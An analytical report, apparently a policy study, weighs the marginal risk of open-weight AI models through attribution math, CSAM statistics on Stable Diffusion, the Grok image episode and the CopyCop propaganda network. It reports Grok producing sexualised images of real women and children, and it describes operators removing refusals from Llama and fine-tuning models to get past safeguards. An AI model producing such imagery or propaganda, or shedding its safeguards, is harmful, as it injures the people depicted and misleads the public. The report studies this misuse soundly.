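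For comparison, the *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a handbook for American judges, cites early research in which people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. At that rate, about 90% of the smokers' lung cancer deaths were attributable to smoking. The guide distinguishes general causation, whether something can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's disease. Epidemiology addresses general causation. Applying a group's risk to one person goes beyond epidemiology, though courts do so anyway. Most evidence about AI misuse, including Claroty's test on a refrigeration controller, still addresses only general causation.

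Lawyers also disagree about harms that would have happened later anyway. The handbook treats these as an exception to the doubling rule, because a product that only makes a disease appear earlier may not change how many people eventually get it. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate the relative risk within a set period after exposure. An AI model that cuts a month's work to a day raises the same difficulty. It may not change whether a gang breaks into a company that year, but it may let the gang get in before the company repairs a flaw. A figure for PN should therefore state the period it covers.

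Tian and Pearl consider the doubling rule conservative because, if there is no confounding, PN can be higher than the formula gives but not lower. A court needs a cut-off like this because it has to decide for one side or the other, but a government deciding on release policy doesn't need one and can also consider the size of the loss. A 20% share of the responsibility for a billion-dollar loss is worth more attention than a 90% share for a million-dollar loss.

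### The baseline decides the share

So far the comparison has been with an attacker who has no AI, which is no longer very realistic. Suppose in the invented example the same attack succeeds 6% of the time with a closed model, 8% with an earlier open-weight model, and still 10% with the new model.

| What the attacker would otherwise have used | Success rate without the new model | RR | Share of successes attributable to the new model |
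|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 2.5 | 60% |
| A closed model | 6% | 1.67 | 40% |
| An earlier open-weight model | 8% | 1.25 | 20% |

The attack, the attacker and the new model are the same in every row. A critic can correctly attribute most of the successes to AI, while the developer can correctly attribute only one in five to its release. Only the comparison with no AI would meet the courts' doubling standard.

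The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model when the earlier one is already available should use the 20% figure. Because the earlier open-weight model is itself a product of open release, judging that practice as a whole requires a comparison with a world that has only closed models, which gives 40%. The 60% figure measures the effect of AI in general, so it can't be used to judge openness.

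The closed-model row has to reflect how closed services perform in practice, where users may have to get around refusals and can lose their accounts. If these safeguards work well, the true figure may be close to 4%, but if they hardly work, it may be well above 6%.

The new model's 10% success rate can also change after release. Tse and colleagues argue that a baseline comparison at release does not settle how much harm the model could cause later. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, where better reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past the safeguards, and further fine-tuning could weaken those safeguards. If users raise the new model's success rate to 12%, its share relative to closed models rises from 40% to 50%.

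Developers have not agreed on a baseline. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, found that Anthropic used 2023 technology as a fixed baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that the policies did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they meant. Companies using different baselines could report the same "marginal risk" for models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

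### More attempts as well as better ones

All these shares are per attack, so they leave out attacks that would never have happened without the model. Suppose a gang without AI has time for 10 attempts a year. At a 4% success rate, it can expect 0.4 successes. With the new model, it makes 50 attempts at a 10% success rate and can expect 5. The success rate is 2.5 times as high, but the expected number of successful attacks is 12.5 times as high.

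This also changes the answer for individual victims. Of the 50 attempts, the gang would have made 10 anyway. Those 10 produce one success on average with the model and 0.4 without it. The other 40 produce four successes on average, none of which would have occurred without the model. So 4.6 of the 5 expected successes, or 92%, depend on the model, compared with 60% if the gang would have attacked the same victims anyway.

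Murray and colleagues calculate the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. They call a rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and a rise in the total number of attempts "volume uplift". To divide the overall increase in damage between factors, they compare the logarithms of each factor's increase. By this method, volume accounts for about 64% of the gang's increase and efficacy for 36%.

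No factor dominated in the researchers' results. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine types of attack, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts bring a greater risk of getting caught, so the gang's jump from 10 to 50 may be too high. The researchers call their numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. In the one scenario that nine human experts also estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did. The estimates date from late 2025, when models were far weaker. They also use an attacker with little or no AI as the baseline, so they do not separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones.

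Openness may nonetheless have its largest effect on the number of attacks. Account bans slow down users of a closed model and cost them money, whereas someone with a private copy is limited only by hardware. A closed model and an open-weight one could have the same success rate per attack and still lead to very different numbers of victims.

Real figures for any of these calculations are hard to get. Calculating a success rate requires a count of failures, but as Murray and colleagues point out, attackers reveal little beyond their successes and victims can only report the attacks they notice. If nobody has yet managed a kind of attack, the baseline rate is close to zero, so PN is close to 100% for any success the model produces. The hard part is then estimating how often such successes would happen. Researchers in biology face this problem, so they rely on laboratory trials.

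### How far one incident should change a belief

Suppose an incident meets the standard because the harm is serious, investigators have traced the model, and the attack almost certainly depended on open weights. How much should the incident change an estimate of the danger?

How much an incident should count against open release depends on how likely it was under each competing view. Suppose one person expects open weights to lead to one such incident every ten years on average, and another expects one a year. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*r*), which is about 9.5% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher. A year with at least one incident therefore favours the higher rate by about 6.6 to 1. If investigators are confident that there was exactly one, the ratio drops to about 4 to 1, because at the higher rate two or more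 incidents would occur in about a quarter of years.

This is substantial but not conclusive evidence. It should raise someone's estimate of the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 87%, from 10% to 42%, or from 1% to about 6%. People who were already nearly sure of the higher rate have learned very little, so those who supported open release before the incident have no obvious reason to change their minds.

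A year without an incident is also evidence, favouring the lower rate by about 2.5 to 1. Two such years favour it by about 6 to 1, which nearly cancels the effect of one year with an incident. These figures assume that every incident is discovered, which is unlikely when people can run private copies of the model. If investigators can trace only 5% of incidents, a year with a traced incident favours the higher rate by almost 10 to 1, while a year without one favours the lower rate by only 1.05 to 1.

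The calculation applies only to incidents that depended on open weights. An attack that would have happened anyway was equally likely on both views, so it should not change anyone's mind. The probability of necessity (PN) therefore has to come first. An incident with a PN of 20% is much weaker evidence than one with a PN of 90%, however much damage it did.

### Small steps that add up

The usual objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that this could end with the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the objection to open weights, calling it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, in the magazine Transformer, similarly criticizes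 OpenAI for approving the release of gpt-oss by comparing it with other existing models, a baseline that keeps changing.

The objection is stronger than it first appears. Suppose that successive open releases each raise the success rate of an attack by two percentage points. The release that raises it from 4% to 6% accounts for a third of the successes that follow, the one from 8% to 10% for a fifth, and the one from 18% to 20% for a tenth. Each release adds the same amount of damage, but later ones look less harmful because their share is smaller. A rule that approved any release with a share below 25% would become easier to pass as the total danger grew.

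Developers reply that holding back does little good once an equally dangerous model is available. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI said it would do so only if the overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitive but doubt that its conditions hold. Criminals would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition seems the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. A well-known developer's release may also reach people who had never heard of the obscure model it supposedly duplicates.

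The Frontier Model Forum says that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If attacks become easier because companies connect more equipment to the internet, a comparison with 2023 would wrongly attribute the whole change to the latest model.

More hopefully, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* accepts that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the invented example, if defenders halved every success rate while the models were improving, the new model would succeed 5% of the time, not far above the original 4%. Comparing the new model with its predecessor would not show this progress, because 5% against 4% gives the same 20% share as 10% against 8%. A moving baseline can therefore hide an improvement in safety as well as a deterioration.

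Some versions of the objection go too far. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic and correctly notes that a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first acceptable. But both would fail a marginal-risk test, because each adds its own chance of a leak, at nearly the full 1%. A second open-weight model adds comparable risk only if it leads to attacks that the first would not have led to. The comparison with laboratories fits much better for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice.

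Other industries use relative standards without letting risk creep upwards. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the principle allows no increase, risk doesn't accumulate. A rule for AI that permits "small" increases needs another way to stop them adding up, such as a limit on the total increase since a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers of open-weight models have to prepare early, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

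## Stable Diffusion and sexual abuse imagery

Sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent have the longest record of any harm from open-weight models. The evidence includes thousands of images, a prosecution in which the model is named in the court record, and, for comparison, a similar surge of images from a closed model. Much of the record concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models from the company Stability AI that turn written descriptions into pictures. The first came out in 2022.

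### What a private copy made possible

Anyone running a private copy of Stable Diffusion controls any filters on it, and users can share versions fine-tuned to depict a particular person.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, looked for such versions on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 that depicted identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they analyzed more closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers relied on names, tags and descriptions and did not generate any pictures, so they measured the supply of models, not the number of victims. Each version may have produced anywhere from no sexual images to thousands, and the count leaves out versions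 shared privately.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) calls the arrival of open image models a "significant step-change" from earlier face-swapping tools, because people without technical expertise could now make such imagery. The evidence was also unusually good from early on. The only misuse study that Kapoor and colleagues judged complete was about child sexual abuse material.

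### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The main figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and gets it removed. Its *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024) compares two studies of a single forum on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. In each study, analysts collected a month's AI-generated images from the forum and assessed them against British law. The foundation's annual figures come instead from reports from the public and analysts' own searches across the internet. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives the totals for 2024 and 2025, and the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the newest count.

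| Period | Where the analysts looked | Criminal AI-generated material |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One forum, 11,108 images assessed | 2,978 images |
| March–April 2024 | The same forum, 12,148 images assessed | 3,512 images |
| 2024 | Public reports and own searches | About 7,000 images, 13 videos |
| 2025 | Public reports and own searches | 4,586 images, 3,443 videos |
| January–June 2026 | Public reports and own searches | 6,310 images (videos not included) |

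These rows do not form a single trend. The earlier studies cover one forum, where a few prolific users posted much of the material, and they include some cartoons and drawings. The later figures include only realistic images. Within the forum, the number of criminal images rose by 18% in about six months. The share of all assessed images that could pass as photographs rose from 82% to 90%.

The foundation's annual count of still images fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025, while its count of videos rose from almost none to thousands. Several developers released open-weight video models in 2025, and the foundation's analysts say that offenders adopted them immediately and may have moved from stills to video. But the analysts do not record which tool made an item, and the foundation cautions that its totals depend partly on where they search. The 2026 headline, that there were 40% more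 images in six months than in all of 2025, is accurate, but 2025 was a low year. The half-year figure is still slightly below the 2024 total, although at that pace the full-year figure would be nearly twice the 2024 total.

AI-generated images made up 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images on which the Internet Watch Foundation acted in 2025, or 1%, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. This is probably an undercount. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that analysts label an item as AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes. As the tools improve, they make fewer mistakes. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) adds that analysts often recognise synthetic material only because they know the victim it depicts.

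Many of those victims are real. Some models reproduce the likenesses of children whom offenders photographed being abused years earlier, so children the police have rescued appear in new images. In the first half of 2026, a British reporting service received 420 reports from children who believed that someone had faked or manipulated a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that ordinary editing software may have produced some of these images.

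### How much of it came from open models

The 2024 forum study is the best evidence on this question, but it is limited. Of the 12,148 images, 1,675 still carried useful information about how they were made, and 1,290 of those identified the main model. At least 897 of the 1,290, or 70%, came from a model anyone could download. The Internet Watch Foundation thought the other 30% might have come from models fine-tuned for abuse, which would usually be altered open-weight models too.

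Nearly all the traceable images point to open weights, but they are only 11% of the sample and probably the work of a few people. The sample may also be skewed, because most of the traceable images came from one popular program and images from a closed service might not have carried the same information. The study links 7% of the forum's images to a public model and does not establish whether the rest came from one. The foundation concluded in 2024 that open models were the main threat, while warning that closed ones were not fully secure. That was probably right, because the large closed services screened sexual requests closely at the time, but nobody has published a comparable measurement since.

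The distinction between open and closed has also become harder to apply. Stanford CIS's *The AI child exploitation crisis is here* summarises an NBC News investigation in which experts and police said offenders use loopholes in mainstream tools, open models and ready-made websites. The operator of a website that "undresses" photographs wants the abuse to happen and may be running an open-weight model, but the customers never handle the weights, so for them the site works like a closed service.

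Court cases can identify the model with more certainty. In *United States v. Anderegg*, the investigation began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent suspected abuse images to a minor. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices. According to the appeals court's opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the sender had told the minor that he made the images with Stable Diffusion, and prosecutors allege that Anderegg had installed it on his laptop. The Independent reports that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them depicting abuse.

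These are still allegations, but they cover all six questions about an incident, including what the harm was, how the user accessed the model, and what the model contributed. The evidence came from a seized laptop and a social network's records. Meta could report the images only because they had left the laptop.

On August 25, 2026, the appeals court barred the charge of possessing the images. It held that a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects people who keep obscene material at home, and that the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons for an exception in a 2002 case about virtual images. The other three charges, for producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor, stand. A concurring judge said that courts would benefit from new guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

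The government accepts that Anderegg's images do not depict any real child. That difference is important in American law, and it also matters for the case against open weights. An image of a real person has a victim as soon as it exists and spreads. If the image does not show a real person, the harm has to come from what the maker does with it, such as sending it to a child, or from less direct effects, such as making abuse seem normal or wasting police time on a search for a child who does not exist. The clearest harms therefore occur when somebody adapts a model to a real person, which is also where open weights add the most.

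### What offenders would have done otherwise

Offenders had abuse imagery long before AI, and they still have far more of it than AI has produced. If the harm is that such material circulates at all, open models have added only a small share to it. But before 2022, putting a private individual's face in a sexual image usually took separate work for each picture, whereas a fine-tuned model can make any number of them in any setting. Many of these images probably would not have been made without open models, especially in 2023 and 2024, though no study gives a figure.

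With 13 videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, the formula for the probability of necessity gives 99.6%, but that is the share attributable to everything that changed between the two years. Closed video models also improved, analysts may have searched in different places, and some people who made videos would otherwise have made stills. New tools must account for most of the increase, since realistic videos of this kind hardly existed before, but it is unknown how much of the increase depended on the tools being open.

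### Grok: a similar flood from a closed model

On December 29, 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users soon flooded the chatbot with requests to show real women and children undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between December 29 and January 9. It estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that 23,000 of those appeared to show children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026),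 in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report a separate New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which gives some support to the 3 million figure.

These millions are not comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's thousands, so they don't show that closed models are the greater danger. The American and British researchers counted anything sexualised, including a picture of an adult in a bikini, whereas the foundation counts only images of children that an analyst has judged criminal. Outsiders could also draw a random sample of Grok's output because it was published, but nobody can sample what people make on their own computers.

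X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14, according to Newswav. The company also promised to block such images of real people in countries where they are illegal. X was under pressure from bans on Grok in some countries, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, and from an investigation by the British regulator Ofcom. That investigation stayed open after the changes, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after January 14.

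Even so, the company that launched the feature was able to limit it sharply within 16 days, which no company could do with Stable Diffusion. But that company had also chosen to put the feature in front of a social network's whole audience, with publication built in. Users needed no download, suitable computer or knowledge of models, so central control had also made the harm much easier to cause on a large scale.

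Grok changes the baseline for the marginal-risk claim. In early January 2026, an open model added little for someone who wanted a sexualised version of an acquaintance's photograph, because Grok, a closed model, would make one on request. Open models mattered more again after Grok was restricted. The Grok figures do not show that a closed service was ever a substitute for making the most severe abuse material, which is a large part of what the foundation finds.

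### What followed for open release

Developers first responded by cleaning up the training data. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, found hundreds of known abuse images in a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion (*Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). The researchers noted that these images did not necessarily influence what the models produced. A model that has learned what children and adult pornography look like may combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse images. The researchers still recommended ending distribution of models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible. In 2025, Hawkins and colleagues found that this version was still being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

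Stability AI says it has added safeguards, according to Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet*, and it was the first AI company to join the Internet Watch Foundation. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow child-safety groups' advice, which includes keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Filtering has shown promise against dangerous biological knowledge in language models, but results for images are discouraging. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested filtering with a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery. They concluded that current ways of filtering images of children out of training data give closed models limited protection and open models none, and make the models worse at innocent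 subjects such as playgrounds.

Hosting sites are the next safeguard. They can delete an abusive version of a model, which stops new downloads from that site, and their terms already forbid sexual images of identifiable people. But the sites enforced those terms poorly. The 35,000 versions that Hawkins and colleagues counted were hosted there, and many had labels that signalled a sexual purpose.

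Lawmakers have focused on models made for abuse. Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to create child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries up to five years in prison. After the Grok episode, the government also sped up a ban on creating intimate images without consent, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). AI-generated abuse imagery is still legal in some EU countries, although a proposed directive would change that.

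Developers kept releasing open image models despite this. In August 2024, Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer and better open-weight family, and Hawkins and colleagues found that the rate at which people made versions depicting real individuals then increased. The open video models followed in 2025, more than a year after the Internet Watch Foundation began publishing evidence of abuse.

### Are rules against abuse-specific models enough?

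The best argument for this narrow approach is that it sacrifices almost no benefits. Artists, advertisers and teachers use general image models, but a model fine-tuned to depict child abuse has no lawful users to protect. Such a version plainly does more harm than good, even if Stable Diffusion itself is a net benefit, so the law can treat the two differently.

Targeting the creation of these images, and the models tailored to them, is also more practical than restricting open release. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, and copies are widespread. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged that stopping the spread of general models was not feasible, but that a crackdown on models tailored to sexual images was "feasible and warranted". Withdrawing Stable Diffusion now would mainly inconvenience people who obey the law. A ban on open weights would also have done nothing about Grok, whereas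 a ban on creating the images applies to any model.

Critics can point out that, in the foundation's own sample, at least 70% of the images with an identified main model came from a publicly available one, which an offence limited to abuse-specific models may not cover. The offence would still apply in some of these cases, because many of the smaller add-on models in the sample appeared to be trained for abuse. Enforcement is also difficult. Police can search a suspect's home, but nothing alerts them to a private copy beforehand, and the person who fine-tuned it may live in another country.

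The claim that it is too late to intervene was true of still images by 2023, but not of realistic video, which hardly appeared in the Internet Watch Foundation's records until 2025. Each new ability gives governments another chance to intervene before anyone releases it. The foundation wants binding rules that require AI systems to be safe by design, and its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) cites a poll in which 82% of British adults supported such rules for "uncensored" systems. Britain plans to let designated bodies test whether models can produce abuse imagery, but it does not require developers to have their models tested before release.

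The hardest part of the dispute is what "safe by design" would mean for open weights. A closed developer can meet the standard fairly well with filters and account bans, as X belatedly began to do. If Creţu and colleagues are right, an open developer currently cannot, because users can restore what the developer removed. A strict rule would then amount to a ban on capable open image and video models, even for the large majority of users who never abuse them. A looser rule would require developers to remove abuse material from their training data, test the model, and work with hosting sites to take down abusive versions quickly. That would not stop a determined offender with a private copy, but it would make abuse harder for people who rely on ready-made models, and the download figures suggest that a great many do.

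On present evidence, the looser rule seems better for still images, where withholding one more model would change little. The case for delaying video models was stronger, because offenders had far fewer alternatives in early 2025. Developers released those models anyway, and the argument about copies already in circulation now applies to them too.

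## CopyCop: an influence operation that switched to its own copy of Llama

CopyCop, a Russian influence operation (a covert attempt to sway public opinion or politics), apparently changed its AI model while its aims, methods and people stayed much the same. This makes it closer to a controlled comparison than the evidence on Stable Diffusion and abuse imagery. Nobody has followed the same maker of abuse imagery from a closed model to an open one, so estimates of what Stable Diffusion added have to compare different people in different years.

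The American security company Recorded Future calls this network CopyCop. Its operators have set up hundreds of websites that pose as local newspapers, political movements and fact-checkers, mainly to weaken Western support for Ukraine. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (Recorded Future, 2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In 2024 Dougan denied that some of the sites were part of a Russian influence operation, according to Recorded Future (2024).

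Most of the material on the sites is real news that a language model has rewritten with a pro-Russian slant, which makes an invented newspaper look real. The rest is fabricated scandal, such as forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with false whistleblowers. People prepare these stories individually, and pro-Russian influencers then spread them on social media. The switch to Llama concerns the rewritten news. Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one network, while other researchers use Storm-1516 for the whole operation and CopyCop for its websites. Readers can therefore easily attribute a video's audience to the language model, which had no part in making the video.

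### The evidence for the switch

The best evidence comes from Dougan's own statements. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased against Russian views. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models "originally trained in the West", and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, meaning one altered to remove its refusals. In June 2025 he told French television that he did not rely on commercial AI services, and the broadcast showed a script that called Ollama, the program PromptLock also used to run a model privately.

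Other evidence supports Dougan's account. Recorded Future found a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with private models, on a domain linked to him. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that the network ran an uncensored Llama 3 on its own servers, and the US Treasury said the GRU was paying for those servers. Dougan might exaggerate his independence from American companies, and Open WebUI also works with commercial services, but the combined evidence makes private hosting very likely.

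The exact model is much less certain. In February 2025 one of the sites published an article containing model output that put the model's knowledge cutoff at January 2023. Recorded Future looked for uncensored versions of Llama with a similar cutoff and settled on the two most popular, Dolphin and Lexi. Popularity is reasonable but weak evidence, and the cutoff dates in models' output are often wrong.

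*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard et al., 2026) independently tested the attribution. Seven models rewrote 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites and 2,385 articles by journalists at real French newspapers. The test relies on models tending to change a text less if an AI wrote it. As the attribution predicted, the three suspected Llama models changed the network's articles less than the journalists' articles. But so did two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, and the effect was strongest for Mistral itself. The paper concludes that Llama 3 was probably involved and Mistral possibly. All seven models were open-weight, so the test can't show whether a closed model would have fitted better.

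The same study found that the operators had published fragments of the model's instructions, or its comments on them, on 50 of the 84 sites. One article contained a ten-point checklist with the model's report on each point. According to the report, the model had removed references to other media, condemned Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, and praised Vladimir Putin. The original did not discuss the French economy, so the model had added some criticism under another heading.

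The network reportedly used OpenAI's models at first, but Recorded Future's 2025 report refers only to "Western AI service providers", and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a ban on CopyCop. It is therefore unknown whether Dougan's team switched because it lost its accounts, expected to lose them or disliked the models' answers.

### Output, cost and audience before and after

Recorded Future describes the network's methods in 2025 as "broadly unchanged" and lists the use of open models among its "marginal improvements". That stability makes the case useful, because a large change in results would be hard to attribute to a new aim or technique. The comparison is still imperfect, since the GRU's money arrived along with the private model and the network was also moving into new countries.

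The 2024 figures below, except the article count, come from Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) and its published summary. The article count comes from a May 2024 Recorded Future report, as cited in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. The 2025 figures come from Recorded Future's September 2025 report.

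| | Spring 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published | Over 19,000 a month | No count |
| New websites | 120 in three days in May | At least 300 |
| Cost of running the model | No figure | No figure, but the GRU reportedly helped pay for servers |
| Exposure to account bans | The AI provider could close accounts | No AI account to close |
| Social media audience for AI-written articles | Little or none by early June | No overall measurement |

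Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so the spring figures probably describe the network before or during the switch. The number of websites grew, but that is a poor measure of output because a script can register a hundred domains in an afternoon. The closest figure to a later measure of audience covers 35 sites aimed at Americans. By September 2025, only six of them had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media.

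CopyCop probably did not switch to Llama to save money. If rewriting an article took roughly 2,500 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, then 19,000 articles a month would use 47.5 million tokens. At around a dollar per million, a typical price for a small commercial model in 2024, that would have cost under $50 a month. Renting a server with a suitable graphics card could easily cost more. If the GRU did pay for servers, it probably did so to control the model and avoid account bans.

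Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Recorded Future thinks this explains some of the stray text on the sites, including a model reply that the source text was unclear, with a question about what the operators wanted in the output. The operators' carelessness is another explanation, because the network was already publishing similar stray text in June 2024.

A private model also doesn't protect a website from being taken down. In March 2025 the operators began hosting copies of their French sites at extra addresses, apparently in case a hosting company took the originals down. By August 2026 all 84 sites that Icard and colleagues studied had closed.

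### Operations that stayed on closed services

OpenAI has banned many influence operations from ChatGPT and rates their reach on the Brookings Institution's six-level Breakout Scale. At level 1, a campaign stays on one platform and nobody outside it notices. At level 3, it is on several platforms and has begun to reach real audiences. At level 5, public figures such as politicians respond to it.

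None of the five operations in OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, got above level 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these campaigns for OpenAI, said at the time that AI helped them produce more text and better translations but did not solve their main problem of getting people to see the content. Michigan Public (2024) quotes him as saying that operators without a credible means of distribution would struggle.

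On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced bans on two operations that had solved this problem. A Russian one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees seem not to have known whom they worked for. In its greatest success, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. Polish media picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. OpenAI rated the operation level 5, the first time it had given that rating. The Russians had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors.

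The other operation, from Iran, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles level 4 and the operation's social media comments, which few people engaged with, level 2. So the same group, using the same closed model, got very different results depending on how it distributed the text.

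Recorded Future says that CopyCop's stories routinely reach levels 3 and 4 and have reached level 5 in the past. Operations that used a closed service have therefore spread about as far as CopyCop has with its private model. A ban can also take a long time, as in the Iranian case, where the fake journalists had been publishing for over a year.

A ban does not necessarily end a campaign either. In August 2026 OpenAI closed Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert body. The material on the institute's website had not come from OpenAI's models, according to Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026). The site stayed online and kept publishing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help a user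 linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but related work continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. Replacing one model with another is evidently common, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of groups that use several at once. Some of the replacements may also be closed models.

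The logs of a closed service can help expose a campaign, though. In 2025 OpenAI connected tweets to a series of anti-American articles in Latin American newspapers because one ChatGPT user had produced both. Nimmo said the company could not have made the connection otherwise, according to Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways to to use American*. No AI company has such logs for CopyCop's private server, so outsiders relied on clues such as text its operators forgot to delete and the script that Dougan showed on television.

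### What would count as an effect

An article harms a country's politics if people see it, believe it, and then vote or act differently, or if officials change a policy because of it. The Breakout Scale measures how far a story travelled and who responded, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

View counts are no better, and the available ones come from interested parties. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, list about 86 million views for one Storm-1516 story, which said Zelensky's mother had bought two apartments in the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. Bloomberg obtained the documents, according to Anastasiia Zaikova's summary on the Ukrainian news site Babel. Pink's *RAZOTKRIVENA MREŽA 'STORM-1516'* cites a Ukrainian government centre's estimate that the operation reached over 150 million users in total. Contractors want to impress their clients, and a government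 at war has reason to stress the threat. In the October 2026 cases, the operators' internal reports appeared to inflate their results with misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

Even so, the figures suggest that the fabricated scandals drew a much larger audience than the rewritten news. If each of the 19,000 monthly articles had found ten readers, the network would have needed almost 38 years to match the views claimed for the apartment story. The scandals would still matter far more if that claim were ten times too high.

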